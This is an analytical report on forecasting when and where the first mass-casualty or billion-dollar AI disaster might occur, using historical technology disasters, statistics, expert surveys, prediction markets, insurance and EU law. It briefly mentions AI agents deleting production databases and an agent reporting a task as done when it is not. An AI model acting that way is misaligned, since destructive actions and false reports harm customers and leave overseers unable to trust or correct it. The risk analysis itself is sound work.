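| Authority to act | Almost complete, with occasional remote advice | MCAS moved the tail by itself, though pilots could switch it off | Formally none without a commander's approval |
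| Shared fault | One software version across a fleet | One sensor could trigger MCAS in every aircraft | One database or tool can affect many strikes |
| Time to detection | Usually minutes or hours | Hours for the crash, 135 days to the US grounding | Hours inside the military, possibly years in public |
| Recourse | None in time for the person hit | None for passengers | None for people at the target |
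| Harm per case | Usually minor, occasionally a death | Everyone on board | From none to more than 150 deaths |

Driverless cars are unlikely to kill more than 50 people in one event, and on present evidence Waymo's are reducing injuries. One airliner crash can kill that many, but the systems that fly airliners are still mostly conventional automation, which regulators test for years.

Military targeting is the strongest candidate of the three. One wrong entry on a target list can kill more than 50 people, even without a fault shared across systems, and the approval step meant to prevent this gets weaker as the list grows. Secrecy also makes a repeat more likely. Indonesian investigators published a preliminary report on the Lion Air crash within a month. Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States had hit the school in Minab, but nine months later, other armed forces that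 use similar software still have no official account of what went wrong.

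## How long earlier technologies took to have their first disaster

Language models have been in wide public use for four years without causing an event that killed more than 50 people, unless an investigation shows that AI helped cause the strike on the school in Minab. Goedecke compares this period with the early years of railways and passenger flight. Locomotion No. 1 began pulling passenger trains in September 1825, and the first mass-casualty railway disaster came in May 1842, when a train derailed on its way to Paris. The first passenger flight took place in May 1908, and in 1919 an airliner broke up on its way to Milan, killing all twelve passengers.

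ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so these waits of 11 and 17 years would put AI's first disaster between 2033 and 2039. Goedecke doesn't make this calculation, and most of the dates in it are open to argument.

### When each wait began and ended

The length of each wait depends on which event counts as the start. Locomotion No. 1 ran on the Stockton and Darlington Railway, but horses pulled most of that line's passenger coaches until 1833. Counting instead from September 1830, when the Liverpool and Manchester Railway began running regular steam passenger trains, shortens the wait to less than 12 years. The aeroplane passenger of May 1908 was a mechanic whom Wilbur Wright took on a short test flight, and no airline ran scheduled aeroplane flights until 1914. ChatGPT wasn't the first language model open to the public, since OpenAI had released GPT-2 in 2019.

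The end of the wait depends even more on how many deaths make a disaster:

| Threshold | Railways, from September 1825 | Aviation, from May 1908 |
|---|---|---|
| A passenger dies in a crash | Hightstown, New Jersey, 1833: 2 deaths (8 years) | Fort Myer, Virginia, 1908: 1 death (4 months) |
| At least nine deaths | Sonning Cutting, England, 1841: 9 deaths (16 years) | German naval airship L 1, 1913: 14 deaths (5 years) |
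| More than 50 deaths | Near Paris, 1842: at least 52 deaths (17 years) | Colombian airliner, 1947: 53 deaths (39 years) |

Goedecke's two disasters differ greatly in size. The Paris train crash killed at least 52 people, and some estimates go as high as 200, while the Milan flight killed twelve passengers. If a disaster in either technology has to kill more than 50 people to count, aviation took 39 years to have its first one instead of 11. The 39-year figure excludes airships such as the French navy's *Dixmude*, which went down in 1923 with about 50 people on board.

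A technology can have its first disaster before it enters public use. In July 1815, ten years before Locomotion No. 1 first carried passengers, the boiler of an experimental locomotive exploded in the north of England and killed 16 people, most of them sightseers.

German airships show how much the time to a first disaster can depend on where and how a technology is used. The navy lost L 1 in a storm in September 1913 and L 2 in a fire five weeks later, and the two accidents killed 42 people. A German airline flying similar airships in the same period had carried more than 10,000 paying passengers by 1914 without killing any, so a forecaster who watched only the airline would have thought the technology safe.

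### What two waits can show

The simplest forecast assumes a constant rate, meaning that a disaster is equally likely in every year. If the average wait is m years, the chance of at least one disaster within t years is:

1 − e^(−t/m)

Early trains and aircraft took 17 and 11 years to have their first disasters, an average of 14. If the risk is constant over time, a technology as dangerous as they were has a 1 − e^(−4/14), or 25 per cent, chance of a first disaster within four years, so it would usually get through that period without one. If it did, its chance over the next four years would also be 25 per cent, because the risk is constant.

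Two waits, totalling 28 years, are far too few to estimate the average precisely. If disasters occur at a constant rate, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true average runs from about 5 to 116 years (twice the total, divided by the chi-squared values 11.14 and 0.484). The chance of a disaster within four years could therefore be anywhere from 3 to 55 per cent.

That range accounts only for chance. It assumes that railways and aviation are the right reference class, meaning the past cases similar enough to base a forecast on. If we add nuclear power, which first supplied a public grid in 1954 and had the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, the average wait rises to 20 years and the chance of a disaster within four years falls to 18 per cent. Whether Chernobyl belongs in the set is debatable, because about 30 people died within months but estimates of later cancer deaths run into the thousands.

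Any list of famous first disasters also leaves out technologies that never had one, which makes the average wait look too short.

### Counting use instead of years

The number of years before a technology's first disaster is a poor measure of how much people had used it. Railways and airlines went a similar number of years, but railways carried passengers on hundreds of times as many journeys in that time. British railways alone were carrying more than 20 million passengers a year by the early 1840s, while airlines had probably carried only tens of thousands of paying passengers before the 1919 crash.

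People use AI even more often. A billion chatbot users having one conversation a week each would have 20 million conversations in about three and a half hours. If a conversation were as dangerous as a railway journey in the 1840s, chatbots would have had their first disaster long ago.

The comparison mostly shows that, for AI, it would be better to count actions that can hurt many people at once than to count conversations. One broken axle endangered all of the about 770 people on the Paris train, whereas a bad answer usually reaches one person. An update to a model that handles every claim at an insurer could also hurt many people, but nobody publishes a count of such actions.

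Growth in use can also make the constant-rate forecast wrong. If use doubles every year and the risk per use stays the same, years five to eight contain 16 times as much use as years one to four. A technology with a 25 per cent chance of disaster in its first four years then has a 99 per cent chance in the next four. Safety usually improves as a technology spreads, so 99 per cent is too high for most real cases, but safety has to improve very quickly to offset yearly doubling.

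Forecasts based on exposure have a mixed record. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, the writer Daniel Ford calculated that another major nuclear accident was due in about three years. Chernobyl came four years after his calculation, according to Ford, who is quoted in Pearls and Irritations' *Misplaced nuclear optimism*. The next disaster, at Fukushima in Japan, came 25 years after that, whereas a rate of one accident every four years would have produced about six in that time.

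### The rule of three

A company with a spotless record can still work out how large its risk might be. If an event has not happened in n independent trials, the rule of three puts the upper limit on its probability, at 95 per cent confidence, at about 3/n. The 3 comes from asking which probability p would leave a 5 per cent chance of seeing no events:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If an AI system has made 10 million decisions without a disastrous one, the true rate of disastrous decisions could still be as high as 3 in 10 million. If it made a billion decisions a year, as many as 300 of them could be disastrous, though the real number might be zero.

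Commercial nuclear power went its first fifteen years without a major accident. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*, on Thomas Wellock's history of nuclear regulation, explains that this left the industry with too few failures to anticipate the next one.

The rule also assumes that someone would have noticed a disaster and that the trials are independent, which they are not if they share a fault. Ten million decisions by one version of a model provide a lot of evidence about scattered errors but very little about the next version. If an insurer has updated its model 12 times without a mass failure, those updates count as only 12 trials, and the chance that the next one causes a mass failure could be as high as 22 per cent.

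### Steamboats and late regulation

American steamboats multiplied quickly, and owners rarely tested their dangerous boilers. Steamboat arrivals in New Orleans rose from about 20 in 1814 to about 1,200 in 1834. Even if each trip had become ten times safer, the number of accidents would still have risen sixfold.

Robert Fulton started his steamboat service in 1807. High-pressure boilers on steamboats exploded repeatedly, and in April 1838 an explosion on the *Moselle* killed roughly 150 people at Cincinnati. Congress passed a law that July requiring boiler inspections, but it didn't specify how to test a boiler, and explosions continued. An effective law came in 1852, 45 years after Fulton's service began. It limited steam pressure and required pressure tests and the licensing of engineers, and deaths then fell sharply.

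Railway reforms also followed particular crashes. The passengers killed at Sonning had been riding in low-sided open wagons, and in 1844 Parliament set minimum standards for third-class carriages. Passengers on the Paris train couldn't escape the fire because the railway had locked them into their compartments. French railways stopped locking the doors, and a government commission recommended replacing axles after they had travelled a distance considered safe. Engineers then began to study metal fatigue, the slow cracking that had probably broken the Paris train's axle.

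These reforms make waiting times harder to use because they change the technology after a disaster. Unlike steamboats, AI became subject to some safety laws before any widely recognised disaster, although the European Union has already postponed many of its rules for high-risk systems.

The worst steamboat disaster happened despite the 1852 law. In April 1865, the boilers of the overcrowded *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi, killing more than 1,000 people.

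### The valve at Davis-Besse

On 24 September 1977, a false signal cut off the water to a steam generator at Davis-Besse, a six-month-old nuclear plant in Ohio. The reactor shed heat more slowly, and its pressure rose. A relief valve opened and closed nine times and then stuck open, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's record *Half-trip of SFRCS Causes RCS Pressure Rise at Davis-Besse 1*. Someone had left a relay out of the valve's control circuit.

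Cooling water was now escaping, but the level in the tank that operators watched was rising. They trusted that reading and interfered with the emergency cooling. After 20 to 25 minutes, an operator realised that the valve was open and shut a backup valve. The reactor had been running at only 9 per cent of full power, and the incident had no serious consequences.

Several people worked out how much worse the incident could have been. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, the reactor's manufacturer, wrote in an internal memo that at full power it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the water would have dropped below the top of the core. In January 1978, an official at the NRC, the nuclear regulator, pointed out that operators were likely to make the same mistake again. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, sent a similar analysis to Babcock & Wilcox and the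 NRC. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) found that neither had passed the warning on to other plants.

On 28 March 1979, the same type of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, in a Babcock & Wilcox reactor running near full power. Mike Derivan, a shift supervisor at Davis-Besse in 1977, wrote in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* that the two events started almost identically.

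A light in the control room showed that the valve had received a signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed. More than 100 alarms went off. The operators worried that the system was filling with water, so they cut the emergency cooling from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The leak lasted more than two hours, and part of the core melted.

The Commission concluded that the core would have survived, even with the valve open, if the operators had left the emergency cooling alone. Earlier warnings had called for an instruction telling operators to do so. The Commission estimated that the accident would cost $1 billion to $1.86 billion if the owner could repair the plant, mostly for replacement electricity. The accident had no detectable effect on anyone's health, so it counts as a large incident only because of its financial cost.

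The 1977 valve failure at Davis-Besse was a precursor, an event that would have become a disaster if one or two more things had gone wrong. Some AI incidents look similar, such as the database deletions by the Replit agent and at PocketOS. A Babcock & Wilcox engineer asked what would have happened at Davis-Besse if the reactor had been at full power. An engineer could now ask a similar question about PocketOS, such as what would have happened if the agent's token had covered every customer of the hosting company.

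Mature high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near misses, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for doing so in AI. They also cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not monitoring software, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents, so automated monitoring isn't enough by itself.

### Estimating risk from near misses

Researchers can also use near misses to estimate the expected number of disasters long before there are enough disasters to count. *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) does this by adding up the probabilities that each near miss would have become a disaster.

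A hosting company could do the same. If it recorded 40 occasions in a year when an agent held a token covering all its customers' data, and engineers judged that each had a 1-in-200 chance of ending in mass deletion, the expected number of mass deletions would be 40 × 0.005, or 0.2 a year. The chance of at least one that year would be about 18 per cent, even though none had happened.

Counting actual disasters gives a much rougher estimate. Five commercial reactors have suffered serious core damage in about 15,000 reactor-years of operation (one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima). That is 3.3 per 10,000 reactor-years, with a 95 per cent range from 1 to 10. Disagreement over whether to count Fukushima as three accidents adds to the uncertainty. With precursors, the researchers could track the rate over time, and they estimated that it fell about a hundredfold in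 the United States after Three Mile Island.

The method works only if analysts judge each near miss honestly and think of the right ways it could have got worse. Between 2000 and 2010, about 30 per cent of the significant precursors at American plants involved events that the regulator's risk models had left out. One of the paper's four authors worked at a Swiss nuclear plant, which is a possible source of bias, but the finding that safety improved after 1979 agrees with the regulator's estimates.

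### Why the largest accident dominates

Near misses help to estimate how often accidents happen, but the total damage depends mostly on how bad the worst one is. Nuclear losses have a heavy tail, which means that a few very large events make up most of the total. Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2012), in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, fitted a power law to 99 nuclear events:

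chance that a loss is at least S = C / S^μ

C is a constant, and the exponent μ determines how quickly large losses become rare. The estimated value of μ is about 0.7. Since 10^0.7 is about 5, losses ten times larger are only about five times rarer. Human height doesn't follow this pattern, since a few people are over two metres tall but nobody is over 20 metres tall.

Events that cause ten times the damage happen a fifth as often, so those costing $1 billion to $10 billion contribute about twice as much to total damage as those costing $100 million to $1 billion. Events costing $10 billion to $100 billion contribute twice as much again. An average taken over years without the largest events will therefore be far too low.

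*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) expanded the data to 174 events between 1946 and 2014, counting any that caused a death or at least $50,000 in damage. It converted all the harm into dollars, valuing each death at $6 million. Fukushima alone accounted for nearly 60 per cent of the damage, so the total in 2010 was less than half of the total through 2014.

Nuclear accidents costing at least $20 million became rarer from the 1970s. After about 1980, their median loss also fell, from $283 million to $77 million, but the distribution of losses developed a heavier tail, with an exponent of about 0.55. Wheatley and colleagues suggest that the reforms after Three Mile Island, such as full control-room simulators and new emergency procedures, reduced moderate accidents without preventing extreme ones. Plants may also have started reporting more small events,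 which would by itself lower the median.

The 2012 analysis found no significant change in the tail at any point, although the rate of incidents fell by about 70 per cent after Chernobyl. The two papers differ on whether the tail got heavier, but neither found that it got lighter. A fall in the number of AI incidents would likewise be weak evidence that the worst possible incident had become less likely.

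Forecasts from such data are uncertain and can change as events are added. The 2015 version gave a 50 per cent chance of another accident as costly as Fukushima within 50 years, with "tremendous estimation uncertainty". After the researchers enlarged the data to 216 events, *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power*, their summary paper, gave a range of 60 to 150 years.

Wheatley and Sornette later criticised the data, which Sovacool had originally collected partly from newspaper articles and press releases. In *Open Comprehensive Nuclear Events Database*, Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018) describe their replacement database of about 900 events as "of much higher quality", and more than 90 per cent of its events have official sources. Their conference slides for the paper list the earlier study among those that relied on "very limited samples".

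They also object to using cost as the only measure of severity. A plant that closes for months because of bad management can lose a lot of money without endangering anyone, while a near meltdown may cost almost nothing. An AI company that ranked its incidents by dollars lost would similarly underrate the PocketOS incident, because backups kept the loss small.

Losses still appear heavy-tailed despite the criticism, since three accidents dominate the total in the new database too. The exact exponent and the waiting times are much less certain. Nobody has enough data on AI losses to estimate an exponent for them, and it could differ between deployment settings.

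### When an old accident applies to a new system

Choosing a reference class means deciding which similarities matter. Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026) studied this question in *RiskLens*, using 2,034 past AI incidents and 10,443 AI products. Their program describes each product and incident by features such as technology, industry and users, then ranks the incidents most relevant to a given product.

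In the program's first version, a match in the type of technology counted most, followed by industry, scale and deployment setting. The researchers then tried the program with 21 people who knew AI well and added 13 features based on their comments, including existing safeguards and the way the failure happened. In the new version, deployment setting counted most and technology type fell to third. The differences among the top features are small, but they somewhat support forecasting by deployment setting rather than by model.

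These weights don't show which incidents recur. GPT-4o scored the relevance of the pairs used for training and also judged the results. It rated the program's choices above those of a simple text comparison 86.2 per cent of the time. One researcher compared 50 of its judgements with their own and agreed with 86 per cent of them. Tang and colleagues did not test whether any product went on to cause the harm that the program had matched to it.

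Their discussion suggests that it is more useful to ask which circumstances made a past accident possible, whether the new system shares them, and what would prevent the same result. By this test, an incident from a different industry can be relevant. For example, a leak of private conversations from Character.AI was relevant to a digital wallet that stores people's receipts.

The same questions work for older technologies:

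| Past accident | What made it so harmful | Where AI could repeat it | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris train, 1842 | Passengers couldn't get out | Tenants or debtors who can't reach a person | They usually have weeks, while the passengers had minutes |
| Steamboat boilers | Use grew faster than independent testing | Companies give agents more powers before outsiders test them | A boiler kills people nearby, while a model update can reach every customer |
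| Three Mile Island, 1979 | A misleading light and an unshared warning | An agent reports a task as done when it isn't | Nuclear plants already had a national regulator that received reports |

Similarities can also go out of date. Autonomous agents made up 1.0 per cent of the products in the RiskLens data up to October 2024 and 18.0 per cent of those added between then and June 2026. Most of the older incidents therefore involve products that could not act on their own.

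### What the analogies can forecast

With Robodebt, the Therac-25 and the 737 MAX, as with Davis-Besse, someone had reported the problem before most of the harm occurred, but the people in charge kept the system running. The most dependable forecast from these cases is that the first large AI disaster will probably also involve a fault that somebody had already seen on a smaller scale.

Working backwards from disasters makes warnings look more accurate than they are. The 2018 nuclear database lists 430 power-plant events that meaningfully affected the risk of core damage, but only five reactors later had core damage. That is about one in 90, and the true share is lower because the database omits many minor events. Someone who predicted a meltdown after every warning would nearly always have been wrong. Even so, fixing the relief valves and the instructions after 1977 would have cost much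 less than Three Mile Island did.

The date of the first AI disaster can't be predicted. The estimated chance of one within four years ranges from 3 to 55 per cent, which is consistent with almost any opinion about AI. The estimate also assumes that the rate of disasters is constant, which is unlikely because AI use is growing fast.

The train and airliner analogies also don't help predict which sector the first AI disaster will happen in. Trains and airliners mostly carry people, whereas the same language model can chase a debt, refuse an insurance claim or delete a database. The time before the first train disaster in 1842 and the first airliner disaster in 1919 is therefore not evidence for or against Goedecke's guess that the first AI disaster will involve debt recovery, healthcare or landlords.

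## What experts, forecasters and insurers expect

Experts and forecasters mostly expect a large AI incident to come from infrastructure, computer networks or war. They rarely mention debt recovery, healthcare or housing, the settings Goedecke suggests. But many of the questions they answered excluded accumulated harm, so their answers are only weak evidence against his guess.

### The Delphi study of 272 experts

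*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions in several anonymous rounds and see each other's answers and reasons between rounds. Its three rounds took place between September and November 2025. Of the 272 experts recruited from 37 countries, 214 completed all three.

The study covered 24 risks, such as fraud, loss of privacy and cyberattacks. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. They divided 100 points among five levels of harm that the risk might cause over the next five years:

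| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | None or minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| Minor | Worse injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

The threshold for the top level, "catastrophic", is far above most of those used for AI incidents. The CrowdStrike outage and the strike on the school in Minab would be "severe", and an accident that killed 60 people would only be "substantial". A loss of $50 billion doesn't fit any level, because Saeri and colleagues raised the catastrophic threshold from $10 billion without changing the level below it. They raised it because some risks already cost more than $10 billion each year.

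The full scale also covers eight other kinds of harm, including damage to democracy and privacy. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, told experts to use the highest level that applied. Experts could therefore rate a risk as catastrophic even if it would kill no one, for example if it would end privacy worldwide.

Experts estimated the chance that each of 24 AI risks would cause catastrophic harm by 2030 if nobody added further safeguards. AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, ranked highest at 21.5 per cent, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21.0 per cent. Eighteen of the risks had a chance of at least 10 per cent. With cost-effective safeguards, the top two both fell to 12 per cent, but no risk fell below 5 per cent.

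### What a vulnerable sector is

The experts also rated how vulnerable each of 14 sectors was to each risk, from 1 to 5. They gave the highest ratings to information, national security and finance. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* includes telecommunications and data processing, as well as publishing, in the information sector. Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, said in an interview with Burnham, *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, that the main dangers were false content and loss of privacy in the information sector, cyberattacks and weapons in national security, and fraud and market manipulation in finance.

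Health care had a median rating of 4 for loss of privacy, discrimination, and overreliance on AI. The experts also rated real estate, which includes property managers, but Saeri and colleagues don't single it out as especially vulnerable or safe.

A vulnerability rating combines exposure, meaning how much a sector uses or depends on AI, with sensitivity, meaning how badly it would be harmed if something went wrong. It does not measure the probability of an incident. A bank that receives thousands of AI-written scams a day could score 5 for fraud even if none of them ever cost more than $10,000, and so could a bank with a 30 per cent chance of losing $1 billion.

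The ratings also measure harm to the sector, which may differ from the harm the sector does to other people. An insurer that wrongly refuses nursing care saves money while the patient suffers. One expert similarly objected that a bank is highly vulnerable to biased AI but the person it refuses a loan is extremely vulnerable. The study rated members of the public separately, at 4 or 5 for nearly every risk, but didn't compare their vulnerability as tenants, patients or debtors.

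Goedecke's settings are also hard to find among the 14 sectors. Refused medical cover falls under "finance and insurance" rather than health care, and benefit recovery falls under public administration. The industry classification that the study adapted puts debt collection agencies under business support. Experts explained finance's high rating mainly by fraud, security flaws and system failures, so it is weak evidence of the risk from refused insurance claims.

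### How far to trust the percentages

Saeri and colleagues say their percentages summarise what experts believe and are not measured frequencies. They did not ask for the chance that at least one of the risks would become catastrophic. If 18 risks each had a 10 per cent chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9^18, or 85 per cent. If all 18 depended on the same event, it would be 10 per cent.

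The experts may also have been unusually worried. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk probably take it more seriously than their colleagues do, and these experts rated only the risks they specialised in. Earlier research found that specialists often assign much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than people with a record of accurate forecasts. Slattery told Burnham, "We're not saying these things are definitely going to happen."

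The ranking also depended on the question asked. Overreliance and unsafe use, which includes emotional dependence on chatbots, came eighth when all 272 experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, but 20th by expected severity.

### The forecasting panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) contains a more useful forecast for comparing large incidents, because it uses a much lower death threshold. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with an exceptional record in forecasting competitions) estimated the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62 per cent among experts, 70 per cent among superforecasters and 35 per cent among the public.

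Experts and superforecasters also estimated when such an event would happen if it happened at all. Both groups gave a 25 per cent chance that it would come by 2031 and a 50 per cent chance that it would come by 2035. Multiplying these by the overall probabilities gives a rough forecast for each date:

| | By 2031 | By 2035 | By the end of 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 16% | 31% | 62% |
| Superforecasters | 18% | 35% | 70% |

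The forecasters most often expected the event to come from cyberattacks or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and the deliberate use of AI as a weapon. Debt, insurance and housing are not among the main causes. The Institute's summary does not give a probability for each cause.

The threshold partly explains why, since even mass wrongful evictions could fall short of both limits, and any deaths from refused medical care would be spread over years and hard to count. The panel's ranking is therefore good evidence about sudden disasters but not about harm that builds up over time.

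The experts also disagree a lot, which the medians don't show. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the panel, reports that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from differences between experts and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty.

The panel did forecast one kind of accumulated loss, the amount Americans report losing to cyber-enabled crime each year. They reported nearly $21 billion to the FBI in 2025, and the median expert expected $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. These totals include crimes that don't involve AI, but the $24 billion difference between the two scenarios is far more than the CrowdStrike outage cost. That difference would not count as one event, because it would come from a huge number of separate crimes.

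### Which disasters the prediction sites count

Two public forecasting sites have hosted questions about smaller disasters over shorter periods. Metaculus combines forecasts from volunteers, and Manifold is a betting market that mostly uses play money.

Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* covers events that cause at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. An early version of the forecast had a median of 75 per cent and a mean of 64 per cent, which suggests that a minority of its 135 forecasters thought such an event much less likely. By October 2025 the forecast was 80 per cent, from 141 forecasters, according to the page of an older question, dschwarz and will_aldred (2023), *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country*. On that older question, forecasters gave a 1 per cent chance that people would widely blame an AI cyberattack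 for such a disaster before 2025, and this didn't happen.

Traders on Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* put the chance of a similar disaster by the end of 2030 at 71 per cent in late October 2025. The threshold is $1 billion in losses, and each death counts as $10 million, so 100 deaths would be enough. They had given the same estimate in July, but between July and October they lowered their estimate for a disaster by the end of 2026 from 34 to 25 per cent.

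The rules on Manifold exclude several of the most plausible ways for AI to do $1 billion of harm:

- The harm must come from a single event. Wrong debts, refused claims and inflated rents would not count even if they added up to $10 billion.
- The AI must be fairly advanced. Robodebt's formula and the software on the Boeing 737 MAX would both fail this test.
- A temporary market crash that mostly moves money between traders doesn't count, which rules out anything like the 2010 flash crash.
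- The AI must control the harmful act. An attacker who only used a chatbot for research would not count.

Even a faulty update from a major software supplier, the strongest candidate for a $1 billion loss, might not qualify. When a user asked what would happen if ChatGPT had written the CrowdStrike bug, the question's creator was reluctant to blame the AI if a person had reviewed and submitted the code. The creator would, however, count a disaster that happened because staff had neglected to check on the AI. Metaculus excludes disasters caused by that kind of negligence, so a disaster at a hospital that failed to monitor a faulty dosing system might count for this question but not for the one on Metaculus.

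Under the rules of the Manifold question, a military strike qualifies if its operators didn't intend it and it would not have happened under manual direction. It is still unknown whether the Minab strike meets these conditions. The rules also give the example of a chatbot that persuades 100 people to kill themselves, although the question is supposed to cover only single events and those deaths would probably occur on different days.

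Other questions differ in what harm they count. Manifold's *Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths by end of 2035?* adds up deaths caused by a fleet of driverless cars over years, even if the cars are safer than human drivers. Manifold's *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage* counts only harm within three days. Each question had only three traders, so the rules are more informative than the prices.

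In May, traders on the prediction market Manifold put the chance of an AI loss of control incident causing more than $100 million in damage during 2026 at 25 per cent. The question, *Will there be an AI loss of control incident*, had 26 traders. It excludes systems that work as designed, such as rent-setting software that raises rents as its makers intended.

### Why the forecasts seem to conflict

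The panel gave a lower probability than Metaculus despite having 19 more years and needing half as many deaths:

| Forecast | Threshold | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | 50 deaths or $100 billion | End of 2050 | 62% |
| Metaculus | 100 deaths or $1 billion | Before 2032 | 80% |
| Metaculus, larger disaster | 1,000 deaths or $200 billion | Before 2032 | 40% |
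| Manifold | $1 billion, with each death worth $10 million | End of 2030 | 71% |

The gap is even wider at similar dates, because the panel's experts implied only about 16 per cent by 2031.

The difference in money thresholds explains much of the gap between the two forecasts. If an AI malfunction caused another outage like CrowdStrike's, the cost would easily meet the Metaculus threshold, but it would have to be nearly 20 times as high to meet the panel's. Both forecasts can be right only if there is at least a 64 per cent chance of an event that meets only the Metaculus threshold. Most such events would cost between $1 billion and $100 billion and kill fewer than 50 people. A 64 per cent chance is high but not absurd, since ordinary software caused such a loss in 2024 and companies now let AI write and install much more of their code.

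But the threshold can't explain the 40 per cent forecast for a larger disaster. Any event that kills 1,000 people or costs $200 billion also passes the panel's threshold, so the panel's probability by the same date should be at least 40 per cent, but it is less than half that.

Metaculus counts only malfunctions, while the panel's forecasters also considered deliberate attacks and military systems. The panel's probability should therefore have been higher, so the difference in wording makes the two estimates harder to reconcile.

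Only 41 people had answered the Metaculus question about the larger disaster, and the probability rose from 25 to 40 per cent as the number of forecasters grew from 36 to 41. The panel's estimate is more recent and comes from people recruited for their expertise or forecasting record, so it deserves more weight on mass deaths. Lack of forecasting skill doesn't explain the panel's lower figure, because its superforecasters gave a higher probability than its experts.

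The Delphi percentages look high by the same comparison. The Delphi experts gave weapons and cyberattacks alone a 21 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030, while the panel gave all causes together about 16 per cent by 2031, with a threshold of only 50 deaths. The figures differ partly because the Delphi scale includes harm to democracy and privacy, and its question isn't limited to single events. Saeri and colleagues say their results are within a factor of ten of those from forecasting platforms.

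### What insurers refuse to cover

Insurers lose money when they misjudge a risk, so their decisions are worth comparing with survey answers. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that the American insurers AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. AIG said it had no plans at the time to use its exclusions. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

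Insurers mainly fear that a single fault will cause losses at many companies at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company whose AI agent gave wrong prices or diagnoses, but could not afford a mistake by one AI provider that led to thousands of simultaneous claims. If a faulty model cost 10,000 insured companies $1 million each, the claims would total $10 billion.

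Other insurers see a business opportunity. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025, insurers at Lloyd's of London began backing a policy from the start-up Armilla that covers losses when an AI tool, such as a customer service chatbot, performs much worse than expected.

An insurer may exclude AI from a policy without expecting a disaster, either because it lacks the data to set a price or because it wants to sell AI cover separately for an extra premium. The exclusions are better evidence that insurers can't rule out a very large shared loss than that such a loss is likely.

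Insurers also have little reason to study harms they would never pay for. Governments usually bear the cost of their own mistakes, and ordinary policies exclude war, so another Robodebt or Minab could happen without causing insurers any significant loss.

### The EU's list of high-risk uses

EU lawmakers made a different judgement about which uses of AI need the most care. Annex III of the AI Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democracy.

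The section on essential services comes closest to Goedecke's guess. It covers AI that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for benefits and healthcare, and to reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. A European version of Robodebt run by an AI system would therefore be explicitly classed as high-risk. The section also covers credit scoring, the triage of emergency patients, and risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance.

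The Act's list of high-risk uses does not include private debt collection, ordinary rent collection or decisions on private health insurance claims. A tenant-screening tool might be covered if it assesses creditworthiness. General-purpose chatbots and coding agents are also not listed, partly because the Commission drafted the original list in 2021, before either was in wide use. Medical devices can be high-risk under the Act's separate rules for regulated products.

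The list mostly reflects how badly a decision can affect someone's rights. For example, it includes AI systems that mark school exams, which are very unlikely to kill 50 people. The main duties now start in December 2027 or August 2028. The Commission proposed the delay because technical standards weren't ready, so the delay doesn't mean lawmakers now see these uses as safer.

### Which settings each source covers

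The largest disagreements concern accumulated harm:

| Setting | Delphi study | Forecasting panel | Manifold's $1 billion question | EU high-risk list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit recovery | Within public administration | Not a main cause | Excluded if harm accumulates | Named |
| Private debt collection | Within business support | Not a main cause | Excluded if harm accumulates | Not named |
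| Health insurance | Within finance, rated highly vulnerable | Not a main cause | Excluded if harm accumulates | Pricing but not claims |
| Medical care | Rated 4 out of 5 for three risks | Not a main cause | Could count | Some uses, plus many medical devices |
| Rental housing | Rated but not singled out | Not a main cause | Excluded if harm accumulates | Not named |
| Chatbots and people in crisis | Overreliance 20th of 24 by severity | Not a main cause | 100 suicides would count | Not named |
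| Software and networks | Information rated highly vulnerable | Among the leading causes | Could count | Only safety parts of critical infrastructure |
| Driverless vehicles | Within transport | Second tier | Could count | Mostly under separate vehicle laws |
| Military targeting | National security rated highly vulnerable | Just below the leading causes | Unintended strikes could count | Outside the Act |

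The Delphi experts and the forecasting panel both pointed to software and military systems as likely sources of a large harmful incident, although some people may have taken part in both. Insurers fear a mistake by a supplier, which also fits the case for software.

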